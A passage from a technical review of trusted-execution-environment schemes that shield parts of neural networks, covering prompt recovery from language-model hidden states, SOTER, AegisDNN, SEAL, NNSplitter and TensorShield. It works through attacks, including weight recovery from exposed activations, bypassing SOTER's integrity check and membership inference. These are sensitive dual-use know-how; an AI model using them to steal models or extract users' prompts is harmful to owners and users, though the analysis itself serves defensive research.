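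Keeping the early weights secret makes inversion harder but not impossible. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes an attack that works without the architecture or weights of the shielded part and trains only on pairs of images and activations. YerbaBuena's encryption would stop a cloud operator from making those pairs, unless the operator also holds a valid user's key. On a phone, malware that can call the classifier could collect them freely. If the FrontNet came from a public model, an attacker could use the public layers as a stand-in, since fine-tuning tends to change the first layers little.

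A convolutional network loses information about its input in its deeper layers. Pooling discards three of every four values, and ReLU discards every negative number. Narra and colleagues cite earlier work that could recover little more than an image's colours from the final class probabilities. A photograph becomes unrecoverable somewhere before that output, but the published tests only show where a particular attack failed.

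### Recovering prompts from language models

Shielding the first layers hides the input much less well for language models. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token of the input. If only the first layers run inside the TEE, all the hidden states that the last shielded layer sends outside are exposed.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to recover 479 short prompts from hidden states at different depths of a 32-layer Llama-2 model, assuming the attacker knew the weights. They used F1 to score how well the recovered tokens matched the originals, with 100 for a complete match.

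| Layer exposed | Token match (F1) | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

The figures for layer 2 come from a method suited to shallow layers, and the others come from a method that works better on deeper layers. Dong and colleagues note that a small TEE may have room for only one or two layers, and recovery was best at that depth. They also recovered a long medical prompt (4,112 tokens) from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, with an F1 of 86.9.

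*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) shows that the fall to 4.0% at the last layer reflects the limits of the attack, so it is not evidence for shielding more layers. The paper proves that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. The distance between the two states is a smooth enough function of the model's weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. Finding one choice of weights that gives the prompts different final states rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid that small set with probability one, and training does not move them into it.

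The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, which is possible because each hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then fixes that token and moves on to the second. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, taking about 28 seconds each. In the worst case, SIPIT tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but when it used gradients to suggest candidates, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average in tests on two larger models. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight. Running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

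Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested recovery from GPT-2's last layer. Their method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% after they doubled the number of search steps and checked 10,000 candidate tokens at each position instead of 2,000. Most of the original errors were near misses on common short words. SIPIT, tested on 100 prompts of the same kind, recovered all of them exactly at 0.65 seconds per token.

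Both SIPIT and the GPT-2 attack need the weights of the shielded layers, which an attacker has if the model is public and unmodified. For a privately fine-tuned model, Dong and colleagues propose identifying the public model it came from, training that model to reproduce the observed hidden states, and then attacking the copy. They also trained a translation-style network to recover prompts without the weights, using only example prompts and their hidden states. It reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. They tried four defences, including added noise and lower numerical precision, but none prevented recovery completely.

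These results don't transfer directly to photographs. A token comes from a finite list, so an attacker can test each guess and know when it is right, but has no such check for an exact reconstruction of a photograph. The proof also requires smooth functions, and ReLU and max pooling aren't smooth. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. For text, though, no cut between the layers of a public language model protects the prompt, however deep the cut is.

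### Who the attacker is

In all three systems, the attacker is a curious host who wants the user's data. Elgamal and Nahrstedt even assume that the provider returns correct results, because it wants to quietly keep the video for purposes such as targeted advertising. None of the systems is designed to stop the user of a device from copying the network.

Shielding the first layers is nearly the opposite of what preventing model stealing requires, because it exposes the class-specific last layers and hides general-purpose ones that an attacker can often replace with a public model's. Serdab did poorly against model stealing when Zhang and colleagues later included it in their benchmark, but that result reflects its different goal as much as a failure. Its record on its own goal of hiding the user's input is mixed. It hides the picture from a person looking at the feature maps, but nobody tested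 it against software built to invert them.

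## Shielding intermediate or randomly chosen layers

When layers are chosen by depth, an attacker can predict which ones will be missing. An attacker who knows that apps keep their classifier's last layer in the TEE can write one tool to replace that layer and use it on all of them. Two systems can shield layers anywhere in the network. SOTER (2022) picks them at random to keep the weights secret, while AegisDNN (2021) picks the layers whose corruption would most damage the output, to keep results dependable. Zhang and colleagues classify both as shielding intermediate layers, but the systems have little else in common.

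### The case for random gaps

If each device draws its own selection, an attacker can't build a replacement for the shielded part before seeing the device. The image classifier VGG19 has 41 operations that could run outside the TEE, but SOTER always keeps the first two inside, which leaves 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, possible selections.

Shielding layers scattered throughout the network also breaks up the exposed part. The attacker must replace every shielded layer to get a sensible answer, instead of just one when only the last layer is shielded, and a poor replacement early on distorts the input to every later layer.

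Random selection also doesn't require assuming which layers hold the private information. If that information is spread through the network, a random selection covers some of it, whereas a rule that shields only the first or only the last layers covers just the part held there.

### How SOTER splits a network

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *SOTER*, divide the network into operators, so a convolution and the ReLU after it count separately. An operator F can leave the TEE if multiplying its input by a single number µ, a scalar, multiplies its output by the same number:

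F(µX) = µF(X)

Convolutions, fully connected layers and pooling steps have this property, as does ReLU when µ is positive. Sigmoid, another common non-linear function, doesn't, so it stays inside the trusted execution environment.

The TEE sends each eligible operator to the GPU with a default probability of 80%. About 20% stay inside, though the number varies between draws. Some of those that stay are ReLUs and pooling steps, which have no weights to hide. Shen and colleagues count 18 operators with weights in VGG19. On average, about four of them would stay inside, including the first convolution, which always does.

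The TEE gives each offloaded operator a secret random scalar, multiplies the operator's weights by it before copying them to the GPU, and divides the results by it.

### A two-layer example

Consider a network with two fully connected layers, a ReLU between them and no bias terms. The rows of the first weight matrix W₁ are (2, 1) and (1, −3), and those of the second, W₂, are (3, 1) and (1, 2). For the input x = (1, 2), the first layer gives (4, −5), the ReLU turns this into (4, 0), and the second layer gives (12, 4), so the network predicts the first class.

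Now suppose both layers run on the GPU and the ReLU stays in the TEE, ignoring SOTER's rule about the first two operators. The secret scalars are 5 for the first layer, 3 for the ReLU and 2 for the second layer.

1. The GPU holds 5W₁, with rows (10, 5) and (5, −15), and returns (20, −25).
2. The TEE divides by 5 to get (4, −5) and applies the ReLU, which gives (4, 0).
3. The TEE multiplies this by 3 and sends (12, 0) to the GPU.
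4. The GPU holds 2W₂, with rows (6, 2) and (2, 4), and returns (72, 24).
5. The TEE divides by 3 × 2 = 6 and recovers (12, 4).

Multiplying by 3 protects the first layer's scalar. If the TEE sent out (4, 0), an attacker could compare the 4 with the 20 that the GPU returned and conclude that the scalar was 5. The values 12 and 20 reveal only the ratio of the two scalars.

### What scaling leaves visible

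Multiplying the row (2, 1) by 5 gives (10, 5), a longer vector that points the same way. The usual measure of whether two vectors v and p share a direction is their cosine similarity, and a positive scalar cancels out of it:

cos(µv, p) = µ(v · p) / (µ|v||p|) = cos(v, p)

A negative scalar only flips the sign. A scaled layer is therefore exactly as similar to its public counterpart as the original layer was.

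Suppose the owner fine-tuned the example network from a public model in which the same row is p = (1.9, 1.1). An attacker who sees (10, 5) can estimate the scalar by projecting it onto p:

µ ≈ (10 × 1.9 + 5 × 1.1) / (1.9² + 1.1²) = 24.5 / 4.82 ≈ 5.08

Dividing by 5.08 gives (1.97, 0.98), within 2% of the secret weights. A real layer has thousands of weights from which to estimate that single number.

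*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider family of disguises for language models. It reports that even if the TEE gives every column of a weight matrix its own scalar and shuffles the columns, their directions stay correlated with the public model. SOTER's disguise is weaker because it uses one scalar for the whole matrix. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), an attack called ArrowMatch matches vectors to a public model by direction, then corrects their lengths by training on the device's answers to queries.

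An attacker may not need the scalars. Running the example's scaled layers without undoing the scaling gives (120, 40), so the first class still scores highest. Added constants and shortcut connections complicate this, because they mix numbers scaled by different amounts.

SOTER also replaces its scalars periodically, after n² inferences for a weight matrix of size n. This doesn't hide the directions either, because each new version is still a multiple of the same matrix. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who records all the versions. Shen and colleagues claim semantic security, a cryptographic standard under which the scaled weights would reveal nothing significant about the originals. A single scalar cannot meet that standard, because the ratio between any two weights in a layer remains visible.

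### Checking the GPU's answers

An attacker who controls the GPU could also return false results, for instance to make a self-driving car misread an obstacle. SOTER tests for this with questions to which the TEE already knows the answers. For each offloaded operator, the TEE prepares ten random inputs mᵢ and computes their outputs F(mᵢ) in advance. During inference it mixes them with random coefficients αᵢ into a new input, sends this along with the real activations, and checks that

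F(Σ αᵢmᵢ) = Σ αᵢF(mᵢ)

Computing the right-hand side takes a few multiplications and additions, whereas recomputing a convolution would be slow. To support this check, the first two operators stay inside the trusted execution environment, because otherwise an attacker who supplied the photograph would know the real activations and could pick out the test input.

Shen and colleagues altered offloaded weights at random 10,000 times. SOTER detected every alteration, 99.9% of them with fewer than ten test inputs, and raised no false alarms. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, bypass SOTER's check completely with a targeted attack. Every test input is a mixture of the same ten vectors, so all of them lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, which the attack isolates.

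The check as described also fails for some operators. Shen and colleagues apply the equation to every operator that can run outside the TEE, including ReLU, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, while ReLU(1 − 1) is 0.

### SOTER's own tests

SOTER ran six networks 1.21 to 4.29 times as fast as running them entirely in SGX, on a server with an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. One VGG19 inference took 45.01 milliseconds, and more than half of that (25.38 milliseconds) was TEE computation for the shielded fifth of the operators and for scaling and unscaling. Scattering the shielded operators also increases traffic between the TEE and the GPU. In a Transformer used for translation, moving data between the two took 41.52 milliseconds, compared with 29.61 for AegisDNN, which keeps neighbouring layers together.

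The secrecy test covered VGG19 and the Transformer. The attacker generated synthetic inputs, equal in number to 10% of the training samples, labelled them with the victim model's answers and trained a substitute. For VGG19 the substitute was VGG13, a shallower network from the same family, and the weights the attacker didn't know started as random numbers. SOTER protected the model about as well as eNNclave, which loses some accuracy because it replaces the exposed layers' weights with public ones. When the attack targeted AegisDNN, which Shen and colleagues had to reimplement, the substitute improved as more layers became visible.

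Relative to the size of the training data, this attacker had more than ten times as many queries as Zhang and colleagues later allowed, but made poor use of the device. The attack starts from random numbers, which discards the directions that the scaled weights reveal, and as described it never compares those weights with a public model. The result therefore shows only that scaling stops an attacker who ignores the scaled weights.

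### When the attacker can see the gaps

Choosing the shielded layers at random helps against an attacker who must guess which ones they are. But an attacker who controls the device can compare the exposed weights and activations with a standard architecture to see which operators are missing.

Shen and colleagues argue that splitting at the level of operators hides the architecture, while AegisDNN's blocks of consecutive layers reveal it. But operator-level splitting is weak protection against an attacker who recognises the rest of the network, because the size of the activations on either side of a gap narrows down the missing operator. If 256 feature maps go in and 512 of the same size come out, the operator is almost certainly a convolution with 512 filters.

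An attacker also needs no preparation to replace the shielded layers, because one download of the public model contains a substitute for every layer. Zhang and colleagues attacked SOTER this way. SOTER resisted membership inference better than the other four designs they tested, but the stolen models were on average 3.76 times as accurate as the baseline in which the whole model is shielded.

Scattering the shielded layers can make the weights of an individual layer easier to recover. If each neighbour runs on the GPU 80% of the time, a typical shielded convolution has a 64% chance of having exposed operators on both sides. The attacker then sees its input and output up to a constant factor. A convolution is linear, so each input-output pair gives linear equations for the weights, and enough equations determine them up to that factor. For a fully connected layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs,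 512 independent inputs would be enough in principle, and SOTER keeps the same scalar for 262,144 inferences. The attacker would have to separate real activations from the test inputs, which Saini and colleagues' attack suggests is feasible. Shen and colleagues did not test this approach. It works far less well on a block of consecutive shielded layers, because the ReLUs inside the block are hidden.

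Drawing the selection on the device creates another weakness. SOTER selects its operators in a preparation phase, which it can restart when a check fails. If the restart draws a new selection, an attacker can force new draws by tampering with results. Apart from the first two operators, which always stay inside, a given operator has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of staying inside through three draws. Drawing once and storing the selection would prevent this on a single device, but an attacker with several phones could combine what each one exposes. Shipping the same selection to every phone would prevent that too, but the selection would no longer be unpredictable, because inspecting one phone would reveal it for all of them.

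### AegisDNN and damage from faults

*AegisDNN* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues) defends against attackers who change bits in memory to make a network give wrong answers. One method, rowhammer, accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%. SGX detects such changes to its own memory, but AlexNet took more than 40 times as long in SGX as on a GPU, which is too slow for a self-driving car that needs answers by a deadline.

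AegisDNN therefore measures two things for each layer: the longest time it takes on the GPU and in SGX, and its silent data corruption probability. For the second, the researchers inject faults into one layer's weights or input and count how often the predicted class changes. Testing every combination of shielded layers would take an estimated 33 years for AlexNet, so they test a sample and fit a linear regression to predict the rest. An optimisation algorithm then chooses the set of shielded layers S that solves

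minimise Σⱼ Cⱼ(S)/T, subject to 1 − sdc(S) ≥ D

where Cⱼ(S) is the time layer j takes on its assigned processor, including data transfers, T is the interval between requests, sdc(S) is the predicted probability of a changed answer, and D is the required dependability. If time is left over, the algorithm raises D.

The time a layer takes to run in SGX often matters more than its sensitivity to faults. Faults in the weights of AlexNet's layer 19 changed the answer 39% of the time, and the layer took 262 milliseconds in SGX. Faults in layer 17 changed the answer only 9% of the time, and that layer took 1,184 milliseconds, so shielding it takes longer and does less good. The algorithm also tends to choose neighbouring layers, because the activations passing between them then stay inside SGX as well, so it groups the shielded layers instead of scattering unshielded ones among them.

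In the main experiment, seven tasks modelled on a self-driving car shared one computer, with deadlines of 30 to 300 milliseconds. Under the strongest fault attack, 93.1% of AegisDNN's answers matched the fault-free ones, compared with 57.9% on an unprotected GPU. AegisDNN missed 1.5% of deadlines, compared with about 97% when everything ran in SGX. On a second workload, AegisDNN kept 99.5% of answers correct under a bit-flip attack that left the unprotected GPU with no correct answers. These are strong results for the problem the system addresses, since the attackers knew all the weights and could use them to choose their targets.

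The fault score measures how much the model's output depends on a layer, not how much the layer's weights would help someone steal the model. The output can depend heavily on a layer whose weights fine-tuning barely changed from a version anyone can download. The selection also changes with the deadline and the hardware, neither of which affects how private a weight is. AlexNet's layer 17 is a poor candidate for shielding against faults, but it is a fully connected layer that holds more than half of the network's weights. AegisDNN does not disguise the weights it leaves unshielded, so a schedule that put this layer on the GPU would let anyone who can read the GPU's memory copy most of the model.

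## Shielding only the largest weights

In *Model Protection* (2022), Hou and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each layer inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and expose the rest. The attacker therefore never gets a complete layer, whereas shielding whole layers exposes all the others in full. Zhang and colleagues, who call the scheme Magnitude, found no other of its kind in their survey of partial shielding. The scheme's recommended setting puts 1% of the weights and all the ReLUs in the TEE.

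### The argument from pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by deleting weights. The usual procedure deletes the weights closest to zero and then trains the rest a little longer. This works because a layer multiplies each weight by an input value, so a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the result. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, cite pruning studies in which networks regained their original accuracy when retrained without their small weights. They infer that small weights rarely affect a model's security either. If so, hiding the large weights should severely degrade a stolen copy.

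Hiding 1% of the weights also takes little memory. A ResNet18 for small images has about 11.17 million weights, so the TEE would store about 112,000 of them, along with their positions. At four bytes per value and four per position, the total is about 0.9 MB, well within the 14 MiB that DarkneTZ's trusted application had.

The pruning evidence supports only part of this argument. It shows that a network can work without its small weights after the large ones are retrained. A thief has the small weights but not the large ones, and can also retrain. Pruning studies don't show how much of the network's performance retraining would recover in that case.

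### Splitting a matrix in two

The scheme relies on the fact that matrix multiplication is linear. If W_L contains the large entries of a weight matrix W, with zeros everywhere else, and W_S contains the small ones, then

Wx = W_L x + W_S x

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has the rows (3.0, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.1, 4.0), and we hide the largest entry in each row. For the input x = (1, 3, 1), the computation is as follows.

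1. The GPU holds W_S, with rows (0, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.1, 0), and returns (0.7, 0.2).
2. The TEE holds the 3.0, the 4.0 and their positions, and computes (3.0, 4.0).
3. The TEE adds the two results to get (3.7, 4.2) and applies the ReLU, which changes neither number.

If these two numbers were the class scores, the network would predict the second class. A thief who copied only the GPU's weights would get (0.7, 0.2) and predict the first class.

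The ReLUs belong inside the TEE because the two partial results have to be added before the ReLU. If the partial results for one output are 2 and −3, the ReLU of their sum is 0, but applying the ReLU to each part and then adding gives 2.

This arrangement does little arithmetic in the TEE but moves a lot of data in and out of it. Counting only the operations inside the TEE misses this transfer. The output of every convolution enters the TEE, and the result after the ReLU leaves for the next layer. In VGG-16, the 13 convolutions produce about 13.5 million numbers for one photograph, 90 times as many as the photograph contains.

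### Solving for the hidden weights

The traffic can also leak the hidden weights if the activations cross the boundary unmasked. In the example, the attacker sees the input (1, 3, 1), the GPU's result (0.7, 0.2) and the activation (3.7, 4.2) that the TEE releases. Subtracting the GPU's result from the activation gives (3.0, 4.0). Each hidden weight was multiplied by an input value of 1, so the attacker has recovered the hidden weights from a single inference.

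An attacker needs more inferences to recover a row with more hidden weights, as with SOTER's isolated layers, and can use only those in which the row's output is positive. But with 1% of the weights hidden, a fully connected layer with 512 inputs has only about five unknowns per row, compared with 512 when the whole layer is hidden. The hidden weights are therefore easier to solve for when a few are hidden in every layer than when one whole layer is hidden.

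Zuo and colleagues recognised the same danger, so their system also hides part of the activations. A Magnitude-style system could mask activations with random numbers r, as Slalom does. The TEE would then have to compute W_S r in advance for each new mask, which takes nearly as much computation as the whole layer.

### SEAL

SEAL, a system by Zuo and colleagues, selects weights by size but is designed to stop a different attacker, who opens the device and taps the connection between the accelerator chip and its memory. It treats the chip as secure, without using a TEE, and encrypts data on the way to memory. Encrypting everything is slow because a typical encryption engine handles about 8 GB a second, while a GPU's memory connection carries more than 160 GB. In simulations of three image classifiers, full encryption cut the GPU's instruction rate by 30% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for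 SEAL.

SEAL divides the weights of a convolution into what it calls kernel rows, each containing all the weights that multiply one input feature map. It encrypts the rows with the largest sums of absolute values, along with the feature maps that those rows multiply. It encrypts the first two convolutions, the last convolution and the final fully connected layer in full, so the actual share of protected weights is higher than the nominal share.

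The security test used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The thief had the other 5,000 images, generated 40,000 more from them, and labelled all 45,000 with the victim model's answers. The thief also knew the architecture, copied every unencrypted weight, filled the gaps with random numbers and trained only those. The copy was 94% accurate with nothing encrypted. It still reached about 75% with everything encrypted, because 45,000 answers are enough to train a fair classifier from scratch. Encrypting 20% of each layer reduced the copy's accuracy to 80%, and encrypting 40% or more reduced it to the same level as full encryption.

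Zuo and colleagues chose 50% because of a second test, in which the thief used the copy to make inputs meant to fool the victim model. The attack's success rate came close to its rate against a fully encrypted model only at 50%, and rose quickly below 40%.

These thresholds are probably too low, because a real thief would not have to freeze the copied weights, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that frozen, unimportant weights may disturb the retraining. They also tested a thief who used the fact that every hidden row must have a larger sum than the exposed rows, but this did not improve the copies.

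### NNSplitter

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) protects far fewer weights by changing them instead of removing them. The device stores the damaged network outside the TEE, and the TEE stores the positions of the changed weights and the data needed to repair their effect.

NNSplitter changes some of the smallest weights. It considers only those within a narrow band around a constant c, the average of the layers' median weights, which is close to zero. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, c is −0.0007 and the band extends 0.0001 to either side. The original values are so similar that the TEE can store c once in place of them all. Changing 300 weights therefore requires 301 secrets, compared with 600 if each original value were stored separately.

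A small controller network, trained by trial and error, picks the filters where changes do the most harm. An optimiser then searches for the changes that raise the network's error most while altering as few weights as possible. It keeps the new values within 95% of the network's original range so that they aren't outliers. At inference, the TEE corrects the output channels affected by the altered weights. For an altered weight w′ with input x, the correction is (c − w′)x, the same sum as in the split-matrix method.

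Across nine combinations of network and dataset, NNSplitter reduced accuracy to the level of guessing by changing 96 to 876 weights (0.001% to 0.037% of the total). Once the weights were repaired, accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of the original. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights did much less damage. VGG-11, for example, was still 91.42% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.78% under NNSplitter.

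A thief can also retrain the stolen model. When Zhou and colleagues gave the thief up to 10% of the training data, the damaged VGG-11 recovered to 48.75% accuracy. NNSplitter spreads its changes across layers, which worked better than changing a single layer. Changing only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Changing only the first layer did as much damage as NNSplitter, but retraining undid it.

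| Scheme, tested on CIFAR-10 | Weights hidden or altered | Owner's accuracy | Could the thief retrain? | Thief's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, average of three networks | 20% of each layer | 94% | Yes, on 45,000 labelled images | 80% |
| SEAL, average of three networks | 40% or more of each layer | 94% | Yes, on 45,000 labelled images | About 75% |
| NNSplitter, VGG-11 | 0.003% | 92.39% | No | 10.78% |
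| NNSplitter, VGG-11 | 0.003% | 92.39% | Yes, on 5,000 training images | 48.75% |

The 48.75% is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues do not report how well a thief would do by training a new network on the same 5,000 images. SEAL's thief also started from 5,000 real images and reached about 75% without any stolen weights, though it had 40,000 extra answers from the victim model. Starting from the damaged network may have been worse than training from scratch.

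NNSplitter also shows that a weight's size is a poor predictor of how much harm changing it can do. The damage comes from replacing weights that are almost zero with large false values. A thief who knew which weights were false could set them all to zero and recover most of the accuracy, so the defense depends on keeping their positions secret.

### Importance to accuracy and importance to secrecy

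The main objection to Magnitude also applies to AegisDNN's fault scores: a weight can be essential to a network's accuracy without being secret. Suppose the TEE hides a weight w and the thief puts a guess g in its place. For an input x, the error in that part of the output is

(w − g)x

Replacing a weight w with a guess g causes an error of (w − g)x, where x is the weight's input. Pruning sets g to zero, so the error is wx and the largest weights matter most. A thief who has the public model sets g to the public value p. The error is then (w − p)x, which depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weight, not on its size. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, so a large weight often ends up close to its public value.

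Suppose the owner fine-tuned the example matrix from a public one with rows (3.1, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.2, 3.9). The thief copies the four exposed weights from the GPU and replaces the two shielded weights with the public values, 3.1 and 3.9. For the same input (1, 3, 1), the possible copies compare as follows.

| Weights used | Output | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model | (3.7, 4.2) | Second |
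| Exposed small weights alone | (0.7, 0.2) | First |
| Public model alone | (4.6, 3.7) | First |
| Exposed small weights with public large ones | (3.8, 4.1) | Second |

The hidden weights account for most of the output, but they differ from the public weights by only 0.1. The owner's training changed the prediction mainly by lowering one small weight from 0.4 to 0.1, and Magnitude leaves that weight on the GPU. The matrix is made up to show the effect, and in a real network some large weights will have changed more.

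Zhang and colleagues attacked Magnitude with the same kind of surrogate model they used against SOTER, keeping the public values in place of the hidden weights, and found it about as weak as shielding only the last layer. They report that Magnitude had been effective in its own security test, but against "naive adversaries" who did not start from a pretrained model or use public data. Such a thief sets g to a random number or zero, which makes it sensible to hide the largest weights. The rule and the test are both based on the assumption that the thief knows nothing about the missing values.

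Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, describe the same problem with a different measure of importance. They considered using the score from ElasticTrainer, a method for training on small devices, which ranks tensors by how much their updates reduce the training error. They found that it overrates tensors an attacker can take from the public model or easily retrain, and that it often ranks tensors highly simply because they have many weights. They instead weigh importance against the difference from the public model.

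A public model would also weaken NNSplitter, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this. The altered weights stay within the network's normal range, so they look ordinary on their own. But a thief could find them by comparing the network with the public model, because a few hundred weights would have jumped from almost zero to some of the largest values in the network. The thief could then restore the public values of those weights and keep the other weights as they are.

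A developer who trains a network from scratch avoids this objection, since the thief has no public version to fill the gaps from. The easy retraining that Sun and colleagues describe remains a problem. SEAL's experiments come closest to this case, because the thief filled the gaps with random numbers. Hiding 20% of each layer still left the copy 5 points more accurate than one trained without any stolen weights. SEAL hides whole rows and Magnitude hides single weights, so the figures don't carry over exactly, but they make it unlikely that hiding 1% would be enough against a thief with that many answers to train on.

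## Shielding the tensors that differ most from the public model

If an attacker can get most of a fine-tuned network's abilities by downloading the public model, the owner needs to hide only the rest. TensorShield (Sun et al., 2025) is the most developed version of this idea. It scores each tensor, meaning the weights of one convolution or fully connected layer, by how much it matters to the victim model and how far the victim's behaviour at that layer has moved from the public model's. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, protecting about 8% of the weights kept surrogate models close to the baseline in which the whole model is shielded.

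Sun and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that partial shielding can work, but they have two weak points. First, Sun and colleagues chose the tensors with the same kind of simulated attack that they later used to measure the protection. Second, on larger images, computations on the protected tensors run outside the trusted execution environment, with the tensors in disguised form.

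### Why no fixed depth works

Sun and colleagues argue that a network's ability to classify images, which is what a thief wants, need not sit at any particular depth. When they shielded more and more of the last layers of ResNet18, the thief's accuracy fell along a very different curve on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on STL-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Shielding to the same depth in every network would therefore protect too little in some cases and too much in others.

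TensorShield assumes that the owner fine-tuned the victim model from a public one. The attacker has that public model, knows the architecture and the defence, and may query the device with a number of images up to 1% of the training set's size. TensorShield aims to match the whole-model baseline and does not try to hide the user's input.

### The score

For a tensor k with n weights, the score is

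Iₖ = [(1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(f(Vₖ), f(Pₖ))]

where L is the training loss, Δwᵢ is the latest change to weight wᵢ during training, f is a method for drawing attention maps, and Vₖ and Pₖ stand for tensor k in the victim model and the public model.

The left-hand bracket estimates how much training this tensor has lowered the loss. A small change Δwᵢ to a weight changes the loss by roughly the gradient ∂L/∂wᵢ times Δwᵢ. Adding these products over the tensor gives its total effect, and dividing by n gives the average per weight. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the formula as printed is negative when an update lowers the loss, and a sensible ranking has to use its absolute value.

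The right-hand bracket, which Sun and colleagues call attention transition, lowers a tensor's score when the public model already behaves the same way. It uses Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions of a picture that led a network to its answer. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps at one layer, weights each by how strongly it raises the score of the predicted class, adds them up and sets negative values to zero to produce a heat map over the picture. If the victim and public models produce the same heat map, the cosine similarity is 1 and the tensor's score is zero. If the heat maps don't overlap, the similarity is 0 and the tensor keeps its full importance.

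In Sun and colleagues' ResNet18, the two models' heat maps looked very similar at the first convolution but differed greatly at a convolution in the third stage. The first convolution's score therefore dropped, while the later one's score stayed high.

### An example with three invented tensors

The numbers below are made up to show how the score behaves. Tensor A is a small early convolution, B is a middle one and C is a large late one.

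| Tensor | Weights | Total loss reduction | Reduction per million weights | Similarity of heat maps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| B | 40,000 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| C | 2,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Ranking by total loss reduction, as the earlier ElasticTrainer score roughly does, puts C first and would fill the TEE with two million weights. Ranking by the average puts A first, although an attacker can get nearly the same tensor from the public model. Multiplying the average by the attention term puts B first and A last. Shielding B alone would hide 2% of the weights.

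In the same example, C contributes most in total and differs most from the public model, yet it scores far below B because its contribution is averaged over many weights. A thief who copies C gets its whole contribution, however little each weight adds. The average measures a tensor's value per unit of secure memory, which suits an owner with a small TEE, but it does not measure the damage from exposing the tensor. Sun and colleagues defend the average by citing theory that very wide networks reach nearly the same decisions in every training run, so a thief could easily retrain a large tensor.

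The attention term also compares weights only indirectly. A layer's heat map depends on every layer before it, so a tensor that fine-tuning barely changed can get a high score because an earlier tensor changed. The score works best for ranking candidates before the test that follows.

### Choosing how many tensors to protect

The ranking doesn't settle where to stop. TensorShield decides that by attacking the victim model itself, for a given number k of protected tensors:

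1. Take a small sample of validation images, fewer than 1% of the number in the training set, remove their labels and let the victim model label them.
2. Build a surrogate from the public model, and copy in every victim tensor outside the top k.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled sample, usually for 100 epochs (passes through the data).
4. Measure its accuracy on the validation images.

The owner looks for a set that keeps this accuracy within 1% of the whole-model baseline. Trying every set is impractical because ResNet18's 21 convolutional and fully connected tensors can form about two million sets. With the ranking, the owner has to try at most 21.

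Training a surrogate for 100 epochs for each k is still slow, so TensorShield checks only the start of training. If the exposed tensors help the thief, the surrogate's loss starts lower or falls differently than when the whole model is hidden. In Sun and colleagues' example, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the loss started well below the curve for the fully hidden model when three or five tensors were protected. With seven, it fell at a visibly different rate, and with nine or ten it closely followed that curve. Once a set of protected tensors passes this check, TensorShield reduces the protected share within the chosen layers until protection starts to weaken.

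The shortcut took 10.9 epochs on average and never more than 20. Sun and colleagues report that it was as accurate as full training for evaluating the sets. An owner must repeat the selection for every new victim model but has to measure the speed of each type of device only once. That measurement took 23 minutes on the HiKey 960 board.

### Choosing which activations to mask

Even when the weights are hidden, an attacker can run membership inference on the activations, which pass between the TEE and the untrusted side in readable form unless the TEE masks them. Masking all activations is slow. GroupCover, which does this, took 0.926 seconds to run ResNet18 on one CIFAR-100 image, and masking accounted for 0.403 seconds of that.

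TensorShield masks only the activations that behave differently on training images and on other images. It collects the distribution p of activations and gradients for members, and the distribution q for non-members, and measures the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

This measure is a symmetric version of the KL divergence that YerbaBuena used. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. TensorShield drops activations below 0.1, ranks the rest, and masks them from the top down until the simulated membership attack performs within 1% of the whole-model baseline.

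A divergence below 0.1 can still reveal a good deal. Suppose an activation is high for half of the members and for 80% of the non-members. The divergence is 0.073, so the filter would ignore it. But an attacker who guesses "member" when the activation is low and "non-member" otherwise would be right 65% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that activations below the threshold typically did not affect the accuracy of their attack, but this may not hold for other attacks or networks.

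### Inside the TEE or disguised on the GPU

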